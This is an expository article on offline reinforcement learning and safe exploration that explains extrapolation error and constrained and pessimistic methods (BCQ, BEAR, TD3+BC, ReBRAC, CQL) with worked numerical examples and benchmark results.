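# Offline reinforcement learning as a way to avoid risky exploration

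## What offline reinforcement learning is and which exploration risks it is meant to avoid

Offline reinforcement learning methods train a decision-making program from a fixed log of past behaviour. In the usual form of reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward later. In the offline form, the program takes no actions until training has finished. It learns from a log that someone or something else produced, such as a hospital's treatment histories or the driving records of a fleet of cars. Researchers use it where trial and error would be too expensive or would endanger people or equipment. The danger may disappear or only shift to another stage, depending on how the log was produced and what happens once the trained program starts to act.

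### States, actions and values

A robot that delivers parcels in a town is always in some state, made up of its position, its battery charge and the time of day. It takes an action, such as turning onto the main road or the canal path, then reaches a new state and receives a reward, a number set by its designers. They might give ten points for a delivery, subtract a point or more for each stretch of road depending on how long it takes, and subtract a great many for a fall into the canal. A policy is a rule that gives the action to take in each state, or the probability of each action. The standard mathematical model, the Markov decision process, assumes that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on the robot's earlier route.

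The aim is to find a policy with the highest expected return, where the return is the sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … of the rewards at each step, discounted over time. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 received two steps from now adds 8.1 to the return.

Many methods reach such a policy by way of Q-values. The Q-value of an action in a state is the expected total future reward, discounted in this way, of taking that action there and following a given policy afterwards. A robot with correct Q-values for the best policy could simply pick the action with the highest one at every junction. It can learn them through the Bellman backup, which updates a Q-value from the observed reward plus the estimated value of the next state:

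Q(s, a) ← r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

Here s′ is the next state, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. (To evaluate a particular policy, one replaces the maximum with the average over the actions that policy would take.) Suppose the canal path has a reward of −1 and leads to a bridge, where the best next action has an estimated value of 8. The backup gives the canal path a value of −1 + 0.9 × 8 = 6.2. If the main road has a reward of −3 and leads to a square where the best next action has an estimated value of 9, its value is −3 + 0.9 × 9 = 5.1, so the robot should take the canal path. However, any error in the estimate for the bridge carries over to the value calculated at the junction.

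### Why a learner has to explore

A robot that started with the main road and always took the action with the highest value so far might never discover the canal path. It has to explore by taking actions with uncertain results and learning from them. One common method, epsilon-greedy, picks a random action with a small probability ε and otherwise picks the action with the highest estimated value. Another, R-max, assigns the highest possible reward to any action the learner hasn't tried often enough, so the learner favors that action until it has enough experience to correct the estimate.

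Neither method accounts for danger. If an epsilon-greedy robot on the canal bank has ε = 0.05 and four directions to choose from, one of them toward the water, it will steer for the water at random about a dozen times in a thousand steps. The optimistic robot will choose the water precisely because it has never been there.

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) listed safe exploration among five research problems concerning accidents in machine learning. Their running example is an office cleaning robot, which should experiment with ways of mopping but not try putting a wet mop into an electrical outlet. They observed that a bad experiment in a video game loses some points, but elsewhere it may destroy the machine, damage property or leave the learner in a state it cannot get out of. They also warned that cleverer exploration could be worse than random exploration,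 because pursuing one bad plan coherently for a long time can do more harm than making isolated random moves.

Engineers often prevent dangerous exploration by hand-coding safeguards. A robot helicopter, for instance, can have a fixed routine that overrides its learned policy whenever it gets too close to the ground. Amodei and colleagues thought this approach was adequate when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them, but unlikely to be enough for a program that runs a power grid. The more general remedies in their survey included exploring in simulation, staying in regions where the agent can recover from even the worst action, and asking a human before taking risky steps.

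"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" suggests a remedy close to offline learning. If an expert supplies examples of near-optimal behaviour, the learner might not need to explore at all. If it still does, the examples could provide a baseline policy, and the learner could limit how far it strays from that policy. The paper points to progress in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from what an expert does. The suggestion assumes an expert who already performs the task well, whereas most of the logs that hospitals, companies and robot laboratories hold are of more mixed quality.

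### Learning from a fixed record

Offline reinforcement learning does not require an expert. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020), a tutorial that set much of the field's vocabulary, defines the task as learning the best policy possible from a static dataset of transitions, each consisting of a state, an action, the reward and the next state. The best policy is still the one with the highest return when it acts. Whatever person, program or mixture of these produced the data is called the behaviour policy, which may be unknown and may perform poorly.

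In online reinforcement learning, by contrast, the policy being trained collects its own data. Off-policy learning is a broader term for any method that can learn from actions chosen by a different policy. Most off-policy methods still collect new data during training. The robot stores its old trips in a replay buffer and learns from them repeatedly, but it also keeps driving. Ordinary Q-learning alternates between collecting transitions and updating the Q-values. Levine and colleagues show that it becomes an offline algorithm if the buffer is filled in advance and the number of newly collected transitions is set to zero. This algorithm often works badly because the robot can't make new trips to correct wrong estimates for actions missing from the log, a problem called extrapolation error.

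Imitation also works from a fixed log. Its simplest form, behaviour cloning, trains a policy to reproduce the logged actions without using the rewards, so it copies bad actions as well as good ones. *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Prudencio, Maximo and Colombini, 2022) names two things that using rewards can add, filtering and stitching. Filtering means picking out the good actions, which takes more than keeping the trips that ended well, because a courier who crossed the frozen canal safely may only have been lucky. A Q-value averages over outcomes, so it can account for the trips on which the ice broke. Stitching means combining parts of different trips. If one courier in the log went from the depot to the bridge and another from the bridge to the hospital, the Bellman backup can join the two halves into a route that nobody has driven.

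*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that an online learner can steer its data collection towards informative regions, while an offline learner has to use the data it is given. If the behaviour policy never reached a state that the best policy would pass through, no algorithm can reliably improve on past behaviour there. Levine and colleagues therefore leave exploration outside the scope of the algorithm and assume that the dataset covers the high-reward regions well enough.

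The idea predates the name "offline reinforcement learning". In *Tree-Based Batch Mode Reinforcement Learning*, Ernst, Geurts and Wehenkel (2005) gave the name fitted Q-iteration to a procedure that turns the problem into a series of ordinary prediction tasks. The first round fits a function that predicts the immediate reward from the state and action. Each later round keeps the same inputs but changes the target to the observed reward plus γ times the best value the previous function predicts for the next state. After N rounds, the function approximates the value of acting well for N steps. They fitted these functions with ensembles of decision trees and made no particular assumption about how the transitions were generated.

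Older texts call offline reinforcement learning "batch reinforcement learning". Levine and colleagues preferred "offline" because "batch" can also describe a method that learns from some data, updates, and then collects more. By the time they wrote, deep neural networks, which need large datasets, had come into use. Prudencio and colleagues date the field's rapid growth from late 2018, when Fujimoto, Meger and Precup published batch-constrained Q-learning, a method designed to handle errors that an agent can't correct by collecting new data.

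### D4RL and the normalised score

Most of the experimental evidence about these methods comes from one benchmark, *D4RL* (Fu, Nachum and colleagues, 2020), which pairs fixed datasets, typically of a million steps, with simulators for testing the policies trained on them. The tasks include mazes, simulated walking robots, a robotic hand, a kitchen, traffic control and driving. The datasets deliberately come from different sources. For the walking robots, a "medium" dataset comes from a partly trained policy, "medium-replay" holds everything the learner recorded on its way to that level, and "medium-expert" mixes expert and weaker behaviour in equal parts. Each robotic hand task also has 25 human demonstrations.

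Because rewards differ in scale from task to task, results appear as a normalised score:

score = 100 × (return − random return) / (expert return − random return)

A policy that acts at random scores 0 and the expert reference scores 100. If random behaviour earns 200 points and the expert 4,200, a policy that earns 2,200 scores 50. The expert reference varies by domain. For the walking robots it is a policy trained online with a standard algorithm, for the simpler mazes it is the hand-designed controller that produced the data, and for the kitchen it is an estimate of the maximum possible score. Scores can exceed 100. In *Minari*, Younis, Perez-Vicente and colleagues (2026) regenerated 31 D4RL datasets on maintained software, and plain behaviour cloning scored 131.5 on expert data for hammering a nail. The Minari library also has a separate collection of walking tasks with stronger experts,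 whose returns are 1.34 times D4RL's reference on one robot and 1.49 times on another, so equal scores from the two collections do not mean equal performance.

D4RL remains the default benchmark in late 2026, according to Younis and colleagues, although newer benchmarks test abilities that it covers only lightly. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) cites OGBench, a suite of 85 datasets that tests stitching, long tasks and random outcomes.

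Two features of D4RL matter more for exploration risk than its scores do. Many of its datasets come from online reinforcement learning, so exploration did take place, but in a simulator, where falling over does no harm. Policies are also tested by running them in the simulator. Fu and colleagues chose simulators because the alternatives were to collect new data from a real system or to estimate performance from the log alone, which they judged not yet reliable enough. They also objected to tuning a method by repeated trial in the simulator, because this leads people to expect better results than a real deployment will give, and they set aside separate tasks for tuning. The practice continues in the *Minari* scores, which come from the best checkpoint, the saved version of each policy that did best when tried. A hospital could not select a policy this way, because it would have to try dozens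 of them on patients.

### Four points at which exploration risk can arise

Exploration can create risk at four points: while someone gathers the data, while the policy trains on it, when the trained policy first acts, and when it later trains further on live data. Offline learning removes the second risk because the policy takes no actions in the world during this training. The other three still need to be examined.

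Collecting data for offline learning may add no danger. Hospital records, for example, already exist because physicians treated patients. Levine and colleagues cite medical treatment as a case where offline learning may be the only viable approach, since a partly trained policy cannot be allowed to choose treatments. By contrast, Raji and Dobbe (2024) argue in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* that companies collecting driving data on public roads expose pedestrians and other drivers to the risk of an untested system. They cite the Uber test vehicle that killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 and the fatal crash of a Tesla on Autopilot in Florida in May 2016. The immediate technical failures were in perception (Uber's software did not identify a pedestrian outside a crosswalk), and neither system was trying out actions to learn from the results, so these are cases of exploration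 only in a broad sense. They do show that collecting a dataset can kill people before any offline learning begins.

First deployment is risky because the policy has to depart from the behaviour in the log to improve on it. A theoretical result that Levine and colleagues reproduce shows how mistakes can build up even under generous assumptions. Suppose that every state in the log carries the correct action and that the policy errs with probability ε on states like those. Over a task of H steps, the best general guarantee on the expected number of mistakes still grows with H²ε, because one wrong turn can put the robot in streets the log never covered, where it may keep erring until the end of the trip. The guarantee would grow only with Hε if the learner could drive its own routes and receive the correct actions for the states it met there, but offline learning excludes that live interaction.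 For H = 100 and ε = 0.001, ignoring constants, the bound is 10 mistakes without the interaction and 0.1 with it.

Many projects follow offline training with live training. Prudencio and colleagues expect a policy trained offline to be a safer and cheaper starting point than a random one, which is plausible, but the policy explores again once live training begins. A borderline case is a system that adapts to what it has just seen while its parameters stay fixed. It may try uncertain actions after deployment and learn from the results, but this would not count as training in *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which uses the word only for changes to a policy's parameters.

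## Why ordinary value learning fails on a fixed dataset, and batch-constrained methods

Ordinary Q-learning can run unchanged on a fixed log, but the policy it learns is often much worse than the behaviour that produced the log. The problem starts with the Bellman backup, which takes a maximum over every action available in the next state, including actions never taken there in the log.

Suppose that every courier in the log rode straight across the canal bridge, so the log has no data on swerving there. A neural network fitted to these data still gives swerving a Q-value, because it outputs a number for any input. That number depends on how the network happens to extrapolate from other actions and other streets. If it is too low, the maximum over actions is unaffected, but if it is too high, it becomes the estimated value of being on the bridge. The next round of backups spreads the error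 to the junction before the bridge, and the round after that to the street before the junction. The network can fit its training targets well throughout, since the targets contain the same error.

### How small errors grow

Taking the maximum of several value estimates produces an upward bias even when their errors average zero. Suppose a state has ten unseen actions, each with a true value of 0, and the ten estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each estimate is right on average, but all ten fall below zero only once in 1,024 cases, and the largest of the ten averages about 1.54.

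With a discount factor of 0.99, the backup overestimates the value of the preceding state-action pair by 0.99 × 1.54 = 1.52. If that state also has ten unseen actions, with fresh errors on top of the inherited one, the next backup overestimates the pair before it by 0.99 × (1.52 + 1.54) = 3.03. The bias is about 15 after ten such backups and about 97 after a hundred. It levels off at about 152, the solution to b = 0.99 × (b + 1.54), even though every true value is 0.

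Real networks don't follow this arithmetic exactly. Their errors in neighbouring states are correlated, and the growth stops wherever the best action is well represented in the data. But the errors can also grow beyond a standard deviation of 1, because the network extrapolates from larger numbers as the targets rise, so the estimates may never level off.

Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, wrote the same process as an inequality. If ζₖ is the total error of the Q-value after round k and δₖ is the new error made in that round, then

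ζₖ(s, a) ≤ δₖ(s, a) + γ · max E[ζₖ₋₁(s′, a′)]

where the maximum is over next actions. Training reduces δₖ only for states and actions in the log, so it stays large for the rest. More data of the same kind need not help. When they trained a standard online algorithm on expert data from a simulated running robot, its returns were negative while its Q-values climbed to large positive numbers, and enlarging the dataset did not close the gap. Ordinary overfitting would have shrunk.

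*Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2018) introduced the term "extrapolation error" and traced the error to three related causes. The log may lack the action being evaluated. It may contain too few examples of an action with random results, as when one courier crosses the frozen canal and the ice holds. Training also weights each transition by how often it occurs in the log, so the network fits common behaviour well but poorly fits rarer actions that a new policy might favour.

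In online learning, the same error can be useful. A robot that overrates swerving will swerve, end up in the canal and record a large negative reward, which lowers its estimate. Fujimoto and colleagues point out that overestimates can drive beneficial exploration in this way. An offline learner gets no such correction, so it keeps the inflated estimate throughout training. If nothing else restrains the policy, the robot first tests that estimate after deployment.

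### Three datasets on which a standard learner failed

Fujimoto and colleagues tested how serious the problem was on a simulated one-legged hopping robot. Its actions are continuous joint forces, so an algorithm can't search a list of actions for the highest Q-value. Actor-critic methods instead train a critic network to estimate Q-values and an actor network to output actions with high estimates. The actor replaces the maximum over actions and, like the maximum, will move towards actions whose Q-values are overestimated. Fujimoto and colleagues trained deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), a standard actor-critic method, on three datasets without interaction.

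The "final buffer" dataset contained everything a DDPG agent experienced while training online for a million steps with a lot of random noise added to its actions. Although this should have given broad coverage, the offline agent's value estimates were highly unstable, and it performed significantly worse than the agent that collected the data.

The "imitation" dataset held a million transitions from a fully trained expert. The offline agent soon switched to actions the expert never took, because their estimated values were higher. The estimates diverged and the agent failed to learn. An expert's log is particularly bad for an unconstrained learner because it contains almost no examples of mistakes and their consequences.

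The "concurrent" experiment is the most informative of the three because it rules out poor data as the cause of failure. Two DDPG agents trained at the same time from one shared store of experience, but only one of them acted and added to the store. The acting agent learned well, yet the passive agent did much worse in every trial, even though both learned from the same transitions. Fujimoto and colleagues concluded that the difference between the two initial policies was enough to cause this. When the acting agent overrated an action, it tried the action and the result went into the store, whereas the actions that the passive agent overrated might never appear there.

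The failure also occurs outside continuous control. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) reports that, on several Atari games, existing algorithms did worse than the single behaviour policy that generated each game's data. The algorithms that scored best also had the most stable value estimates.

### Batch-constrained Q-learning

The remedy that Fujimoto and colleagues proposed is to keep the learned policy to states and actions like those in the log. With a finite number of states and actions, this takes one change to the backup:

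Q(s, a) ← r + γ · max Q(s′, a′), over only those a′ for which (s′, a′) is in the log

On the bridge, the robot now takes its maximum over only one action, going straight. If each action always has the same result and the log consists of complete trips, this version provably converges to the best policy that uses only logged transitions. Starting from any state in the log, that policy does at least as well as the behaviour policy. A single example of each transition is enough. If results are random, removing the error entirely may take unlimited data, so the guarantee would not cover the frozen canal.

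Continuous actions need an approximation, because the log will rarely contain exactly the same joint forces twice. Batch-constrained deep Q-learning (BCQ) first trains a generative model G, a network that produces actions resembling those logged in a given state. To choose an action, it draws n candidates from G, lets a further network ξ adjust each one slightly, and takes the candidate with the highest Q-value:

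π(s) = the aᵢ + ξ(s, aᵢ) with the highest Q(s, aᵢ + ξ(s, aᵢ)), where a₁, …, aₙ come from G(s) and ξ stays between −Φ and Φ

n and Φ control how far the policy can depart from the logged data. With n = 1 and Φ = 0, BCQ produces a typical logged action, which is close to behaviour cloning. With unlimited candidates and a Φ as wide as the whole range of actions, it becomes ordinary Q-learning. BCQ also trains two critics and gives more weight to the lower of their estimates in the backup, which lowers the estimated value of next states where the critics disagree.

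In the 2018 experiments, BCQ was the only method that matched or beat the behaviour policy on every dataset, and its value estimates stayed stable. Behaviour cloning beat it on the expert data. The benefit of learning from rewards was clearer on another dataset of only 100,000 transitions, in which an expert's actions were replaced with random ones 30% of the time and had heavy noise added otherwise. Cloning and the standard reinforcement learning methods did poorly there, while BCQ strongly outperformed the noisy demonstrator.

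### BEAR: matching support instead of frequencies

BCQ draws its candidates roughly as often as they occur in the log, and this can hold it back. Suppose that couriers took the main road 95 times in 100 and the canal path 5 times, and that the canal path is better. A policy that must stay close to those frequencies will keep taking the main road. Kumar and colleagues argued that the frequencies don't matter. The Q-value of the canal path is trustworthy as long as the log has enough examples of it, so the policy may take that path every time. Their method, bootstrapping error accumulation reduction (BEAR), aims to choose among all policies that satisfy

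π(a | s) = 0 wherever β(a | s) < c

Here β is the behaviour policy and c is a small threshold. With c = 0.01 the robot is allowed to take the canal path every time, and with c = 0.1 it is not allowed to take it at all. Lowering c lets in policies further from the data, whose value estimates are less reliable, while raising it may exclude the best policy. The proven error bound has a term for each of these effects.

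Since β is usually unknown, BEAR works with samples. It compares n logged actions x with m actions y from the learned policy by a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD² = (1/n²) Σ k(xᵢ, xᵢ′) − (2/nm) Σ k(xᵢ, yⱼ) + (1/m²) Σ k(yⱼ, yⱼ′)

The function k measures how similar two actions are, so the result is small when actions from the two sources resemble each other as much as actions from the same source do. The actor then solves

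maximise E[min Qⱼ(s, a)] subject to E[MMD] ≤ 0.05

where the minimum is over several critics. Strictly, MMD compares whole distributions, frequencies included. Kumar and colleagues found in simulations that with only a few samples it behaves roughly like a test of support, and BEAR worked slightly better with four or five samples than with more. That is a practical approximation, and they left a sound way of matching support in high-dimensional action spaces to future research.

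Kumar and colleagues compared the methods on data from random, half-trained and near-optimal policies. On the half-trained policy's data, BEAR beat BCQ and an unconstrained learner by large margins, and BCQ's scores were often close to those of behaviour cloning. On random data, which includes every action, BCQ did poorly while the unconstrained learner often did well. On near-optimal data, BCQ did well and the unconstrained learner did poorly. BEAR coped with both kinds of data, but its performance sometimes fell during long training runs, and an offline user has no live score to show when to stop.

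The case for matching support is stronger than the evidence for measuring it with MMD. BEAR did better with MMD than with Kullback–Leibler divergence, a common measure that is sensitive to how often each action appears. But *Behavior Regularized Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Tucker and Nachum, 2019) put several such methods into one framework and found that many of their technical additions were unnecessary. It compared MMD, Kullback–Leibler divergence and a third measure, and found no consistent advantage for any of them.

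### TD3+BC and ReBRAC: a penalty for leaving the log

If the choice of measure matters so little, a simple one may do. Fujimoto and Gu (2021), in *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, started from TD3, an improved version of DDPG, and added the squared distance between the policy's action and the logged action a to the actor's objective:

π = argmax E[λ Q(s, π(s)) − (π(s) − a)²], with λ = 2.5 / (average of |Q(s, a)|)

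The method, called TD3+BC after behaviour cloning, also rescales the state variables to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and changes nothing else. Dividing by the average Q-value is necessary because the size of the penalty is limited by the range of the actions, whereas Q-values can be any size, depending on the rewards.

The penalty discourages the actor from choosing actions that aren't in the log, but a large enough overestimate can outweigh it. Suppose the average Q-value is 100, so λ = 0.025. The logged steering angle is 0.2, with an estimated value of 100, and the critic estimates a value of 130 for an unseen angle of −0.8. Switching to the unseen angle would gain 0.025 × 30 = 0.75 but add a penalty of 1, so the actor does better with the logged angle. If the critic's estimate for the unseen angle rises to 150, the gain is 1.25 and the actor does better by switching.

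On the D4RL walking tasks of the time, TD3+BC had an average score of 65 across fifteen datasets, compared with 40 for behaviour cloning. It trained in 39 minutes, while one leading alternative method took over two hours and another took over four. Without the cloning term, the same learner did badly on every dataset except some of those collected by a random policy.

Fujimoto and Gu also ran each finished policy for ten episodes and looked at the worst one. Policies trained online performed much the same every time, but all the offline methods they tested, including their own, produced policies that sometimes did far worse than their average. The offline results also varied with exactly when training stopped. Fujimoto and Gu suspected that the policies were reaching states the data did not cover. For someone using offline learning to avoid accidents, the worst episode matters more than the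 mean, and by that standard the constraint on actions had not made the policies safe.

Tarasov, Kurenkov and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, extended TD3+BC into a method called ReBRAC, which applies a penalty in the critic's target as well and gives the two penalties separate strengths:

actor: π = argmax E[Q(s, π(s)) − β₁ (π(s) − a)²]

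critic's target: r + γ · (Q(s′, a′) − β₂ (a′ − â′)²)

Here a′ is the next action the current policy would take and â′ is the next action in the log. The second penalty lowers the value of reaching states where the policy would choose a different action from the logged one. ReBRAC also uses deeper networks and layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network, and for some tasks larger batches or a higher discount factor.

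They then removed these parts one at a time. The average D4RL score of 72.2 fell to 11.4 without the actor's penalty, but only to 71.5 without the critic's. Removing layer normalisation cut the score to 38.0. Other researchers had found that layer normalisation helps prevent runaway extrapolation, so part of the protection against extrapolation error seems to come from the network's design rather than the constraint.

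### What the constraint costs, and when cloning does as well

A policy that has to stay close to the logged data can't be much better than the best behaviour in it. ReBRAC scored 102.0 for the hopping robot on data from a half-trained policy and 8.1 on data from a random one. For a two-legged walker, the scores were 82.5 and 18.4. Not all of this gap comes from the constraint, because a robot that acts at random soon falls over and its log contains little information about hopping. The best rival method in the same comparison scored only 19.6 for the hopping robot on random data. BCQ's failures on random data, where an unconstrained learner often succeeded, are clearer evidence that a constraint can itself limit performance.

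This drawback may last beyond offline training. *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* warns that a policy that gives an action almost no probability may rarely try it in later live training, even if the action is good.

One proposed way around the limit is to ask an expert. In *Conservative Query and Adaptive Regularization for Offline RL under Uncertainty Estimation* (Zhou, Luo and Huang, 2026), the learner picks states where its own action differs from the logged one, and the expert says which is better. The learner asks only about actions fairly close to the data, since approval of a distant action could push the policy into a region where the critic is unreliable. The method needs no live interaction if such an expert exists. In the experiments, however, the "expert" was the critic of a stronger policy that had trained partly online, so the missing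 knowledge still came from exploration.

Behaviour cloning avoids extrapolation error because it never estimates a value, so it is the baseline these methods have to beat. With good enough data, it often performs about as well as they do. In Fujimoto and Gu's tests on expert data, cloning scored 105.2 for the running robot and 111.5 for the hopping one, against 105.7 and 112.2 for TD3+BC. For the walker, it scored only 56.0, against 105.7.

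Cloning is also competitive when the policy takes camera images as input instead of joint positions. Tarasov and colleagues tested fifteen image-based datasets, on which cloning averaged 30.3 and ReBRAC, the only method to do notably better, averaged 35.5. For a simulated humanoid, cloning beat ReBRAC on four of the five datasets and tied on the random one, although neither scored above 19 on any of them.

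Some of cloning's poor results come from the kind of policy used. A simple cloned policy predicts one average action with some spread around it. If half the couriers in the data pass a bollard on the left and half on the right, the average action leads straight into it. Diffusion models, which turn random noise into an action over many small steps, can represent both choices. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), cloning with diffusion policies performs about as well on D4RL as many established offline reinforcement learning methods.

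Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?*, identified tasks where offline reinforcement learning should do better than cloning even if all the data come from an expert. They also showed that offline reinforcement learning on sufficiently noisy, suboptimal data can yield a better policy than cloning an expert, especially on long tasks. The mistakes in such data give the critic a basis for telling good actions from bad. In their experiments on robot manipulation, mazes and Atari games, they found significant gains over cloning when rewards were sparse or the data noisy.

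### A comparison from 2026

The D4RL scores above are now mostly of historical interest. *ReBRAC-v2* (Tarasov and Katzschmann, 2026) compares newer methods on the harder parts of D4RL and on fifty OGBench tasks, which include large mazes, simulated humanoids and puzzles for a robot arm.

| Method | OGBench, 50 tasks | D4RL mazes | D4RL robotic hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 2.8 | 17.2 | 16.1 |
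| Implicit Q-learning | 23.4 | 57.2 | 21.4 |
| ReBRAC | 31.0 | 78.7 | 26.6 |
| DriftQL | 52.3 | 77.3 | 12.5 |
| ReBRAC-v2 | 74.8 | 90.2 | 33.6 |

Implicit Q-learning never evaluates unseen actions. Behavior cloning fails almost completely on OGBench, though the version in the table is the simple one that predicts an average action. DriftQL, from 2026, had the second-highest OGBench average.

ReBRAC-v2 drops the critic's penalty and keeps the actor's. Its actor is a normalising flow, a network that turns random noise into actions in a single pass and can also calculate the exact probability of any logged action. The penalty for leaving the log becomes

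α₁ · (−log π(a | s)) + α₂ · (mean squared error + mean absolute error)

where the errors are between a logged action and one drawn from the policy. When it acts, ReBRAC-v2 draws 32 candidates, moves each a little in the direction that raises its Q-value, and takes the one that scores highest on the most pessimistic of four critics. This is close to what BCQ did in 2018. The constraint is still essential: without the two error terms, the average on six test tasks fell from 63.7 to 7.4, and adjusting the strength of the remaining term brought it back only to 18.7.

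On a task with two cubes, the method scored only 8.3, compared with 12.2 for the original ReBRAC and 40.1 for the best rival. Tarasov and Katzschmann have no conclusive explanation for this result. On 185 further OGBench tasks, the method averaged 40.6, and several datasets that require stitching were among the hardest.

Like the *Minari* scores, these depend on choices made by testing in the simulator. Tarasov and Katzschmann chose the design of ReBRAC-v2 through about 600 training runs on six tasks, then picked the two penalty strengths from sixteen combinations. ReBRAC-v2 still led on the forty tasks not used in this selection, scoring 74.1 against 54.2 for DriftQL. Jackson, Berdica and colleagues (2025), in *A Clean Slate for Offline RL*, complain that many earlier papers tuned their methods this way without reporting how much, which makes the published comparisons hard to trust.

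The original ReBRAC paper gives an idea of how much the trials help. On the D4RL walking tasks, the expected score rose from 62.0 for a user who picked one setting at random and deployed the result to 75.6 for a user who could try ten policies and keep the best.

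## Conservative and pessimistic value estimation

The constraints described so far keep the policy close to the logged actions, but most of them don't correct the inflated Q-values of unseen actions. Pessimistic methods instead lower these values, ranking actions by a cautious estimate that falls as the data become scarcer. A policy that maximises this estimate is therefore unlikely to choose actions that are rare in the log.

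### Choosing a route by its lower bound

Suppose couriers have used three routes to the hospital, and each trip earned a reward between 0 and 1. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, Jiang and Xie (2025) start from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages. With probability at least 1 − δ, the mean of n independent rewards in this range differs from the true mean by no more than

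margin = √(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05. Subtracting the margin from the mean gives a lower bound on the value of each route.

| Route | Logged trips | Mean reward | Margin | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | 0.6 | 0.045 | 0.555 |
| B | 90 | 0.8 | 0.143 | 0.657 |
| C | 1 | 1.0 | 1.358 | −0.358 |

A learner that chooses the action with the highest mean reward picks C because of one trip. If C actually gives a reward of 1 on three days in ten and 0 otherwise, that trip had a 30% chance of being misleadingly good. An action with little data can have the highest estimate just because that estimate is noisy. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020) call this problem spurious correlation in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*

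A learner that chooses by lower bound picks B. The evidence for this choice is good, since B's lower bound (0.657) is above A's upper bound (0.645). The robot improves on the couriers' usual route without trying C.

The robot also never finds out whether C is better. Its margin for B shrinks as it drives B and retrains on its own records, but those records still contain only one trip on C. Someone else would have to drive C, and even if every trip earned the full reward, it would take 16 of them to raise C's lower bound above B's current one.

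If the learner added the margins instead of subtracting them, the scores would be 0.645, 0.943 and 2.358, and it would choose C. R-max and many other online learners use this kind of optimism to explore. Jin and colleagues point out that the pessimistic penalty is the usual exploration bonus with its sign flipped.

### Pessimistic value iteration

The same idea extends to tasks with several steps. The algorithm that Jin and colleagues analysed, pessimistic value iteration, works backwards from the end of a task with H steps and rewards between 0 and 1. It sets the value of every state after the last step to zero. Then, for each step h from H down to 1, it does the following:

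1. Estimate the Bellman backup for each state and action from the log, as the expected reward plus the expected value of the next state.
2. Calculate a margin Γ(s, a) for the error in that estimate.
3. Set Q(s, a) to the estimate minus Γ(s, a), raising negative results to 0 and capping the rest at H − h + 1, the most that the remaining steps can earn.
4. Choose the action with the highest Q(s, a) in each state, and use that number as the state's value in the next round.

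With finitely many states and actions, the margin can depend on n, the number of times the log contains the action in that state. *Towards Instance-Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism* (2021) gives a version in which Γ is proportional to H/√n, times a logarithmic factor. Penalties also lower the value estimates of earlier actions. If every way onward from a square has a margin of 0.5, the estimated value of taking the street to that square drops by 0.5 on top of the street's own margin, however well the couriers know that street.

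Jin and colleagues proved that if Γ is at least as large as the error of the estimated backup for every state and action, then

best possible value − value of the learned policy ≤ 2 × (expected sum of Γ along the path of the best policy)

The bound depends only on the best policy's path, so gaps in the log elsewhere do not weaken it. In the three-route example, if B is the best route, the learner loses at most 2 × 0.143 = 0.286. If C is the best route, the bound is 2.72, which guarantees nothing when rewards cannot exceed 1. (The margins would have to be slightly wider for all three to hold at once with 95% confidence.) A useful guarantee therefore requires the log to cover the path of at least one good policy. Jin and colleagues also proved that, for tasks in which rewards and transitions are linear functions of known features, no algorithm can do much better in the worst case.

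Γ is hard to find. Counting works for three routes, and linear models have a formula, but a deep network that takes camera images or joint positions as input will hardly ever receive the same state twice, so practical methods need a substitute for the count.

### Conservative Q-learning

Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, avoided estimating uncertainty altogether. Their method, CQL, adds two terms to the usual training loss of the critic:

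loss = α · E[ln Σ exp Q(s, a)] − α · E[Q(s, a) for logged a] + ½ · E[(Q(s, a) − target)²]

The sum in the first term runs over all available actions. Its logarithm is a soft maximum, a smooth function slightly above the highest Q-value, so minimising it lowers whichever Q-values are currently highest. The second term raises the values of logged actions. The third, the Bellman error, moves the values of logged actions towards their Bellman backups. The weight α scales the first two terms.

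Suppose that on the canal bridge the critic assigns a value of 8 to going straight, which every courier did, and 10 to swerving, which none did. The soft maximum of these values is 10.13. Its slope implies that the first two terms together push the value of swerving down and the value of going straight up, each with strength 0.88α. The Bellman error resists the rise because the log contains data on going straight, but the log has no data on swerving that would resist the fall. Once the value of swerving has fallen to 4, the push has weakened to about 0.02α, so the penalty acts mainly on unseen actions that the critic values highly.

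A simpler version of the loss pushes down the actions of the current policy π instead of the soft maximum. With finitely many states and actions, each update then has an exact solution:

Q(s, a) = backup − α · (π(a | s) / β(a | s) − 1)

Here β(a | s) is the fraction of the time that the behaviour policy took action a in state s. The penalty depends on this fraction, not on the number of examples. In the three-route log, a policy that always takes A has a penalty of about 0.1α, compared with 10α for B and 990α for C. Among policies that stick to one route, CQL would pick C for α below about 0.0002, B for α between that and 0.02, and A above 0.02. If α is too small, the learner chooses C on the evidence of a single trip, and if α is too large, it stays on A, the couriers' usual route.

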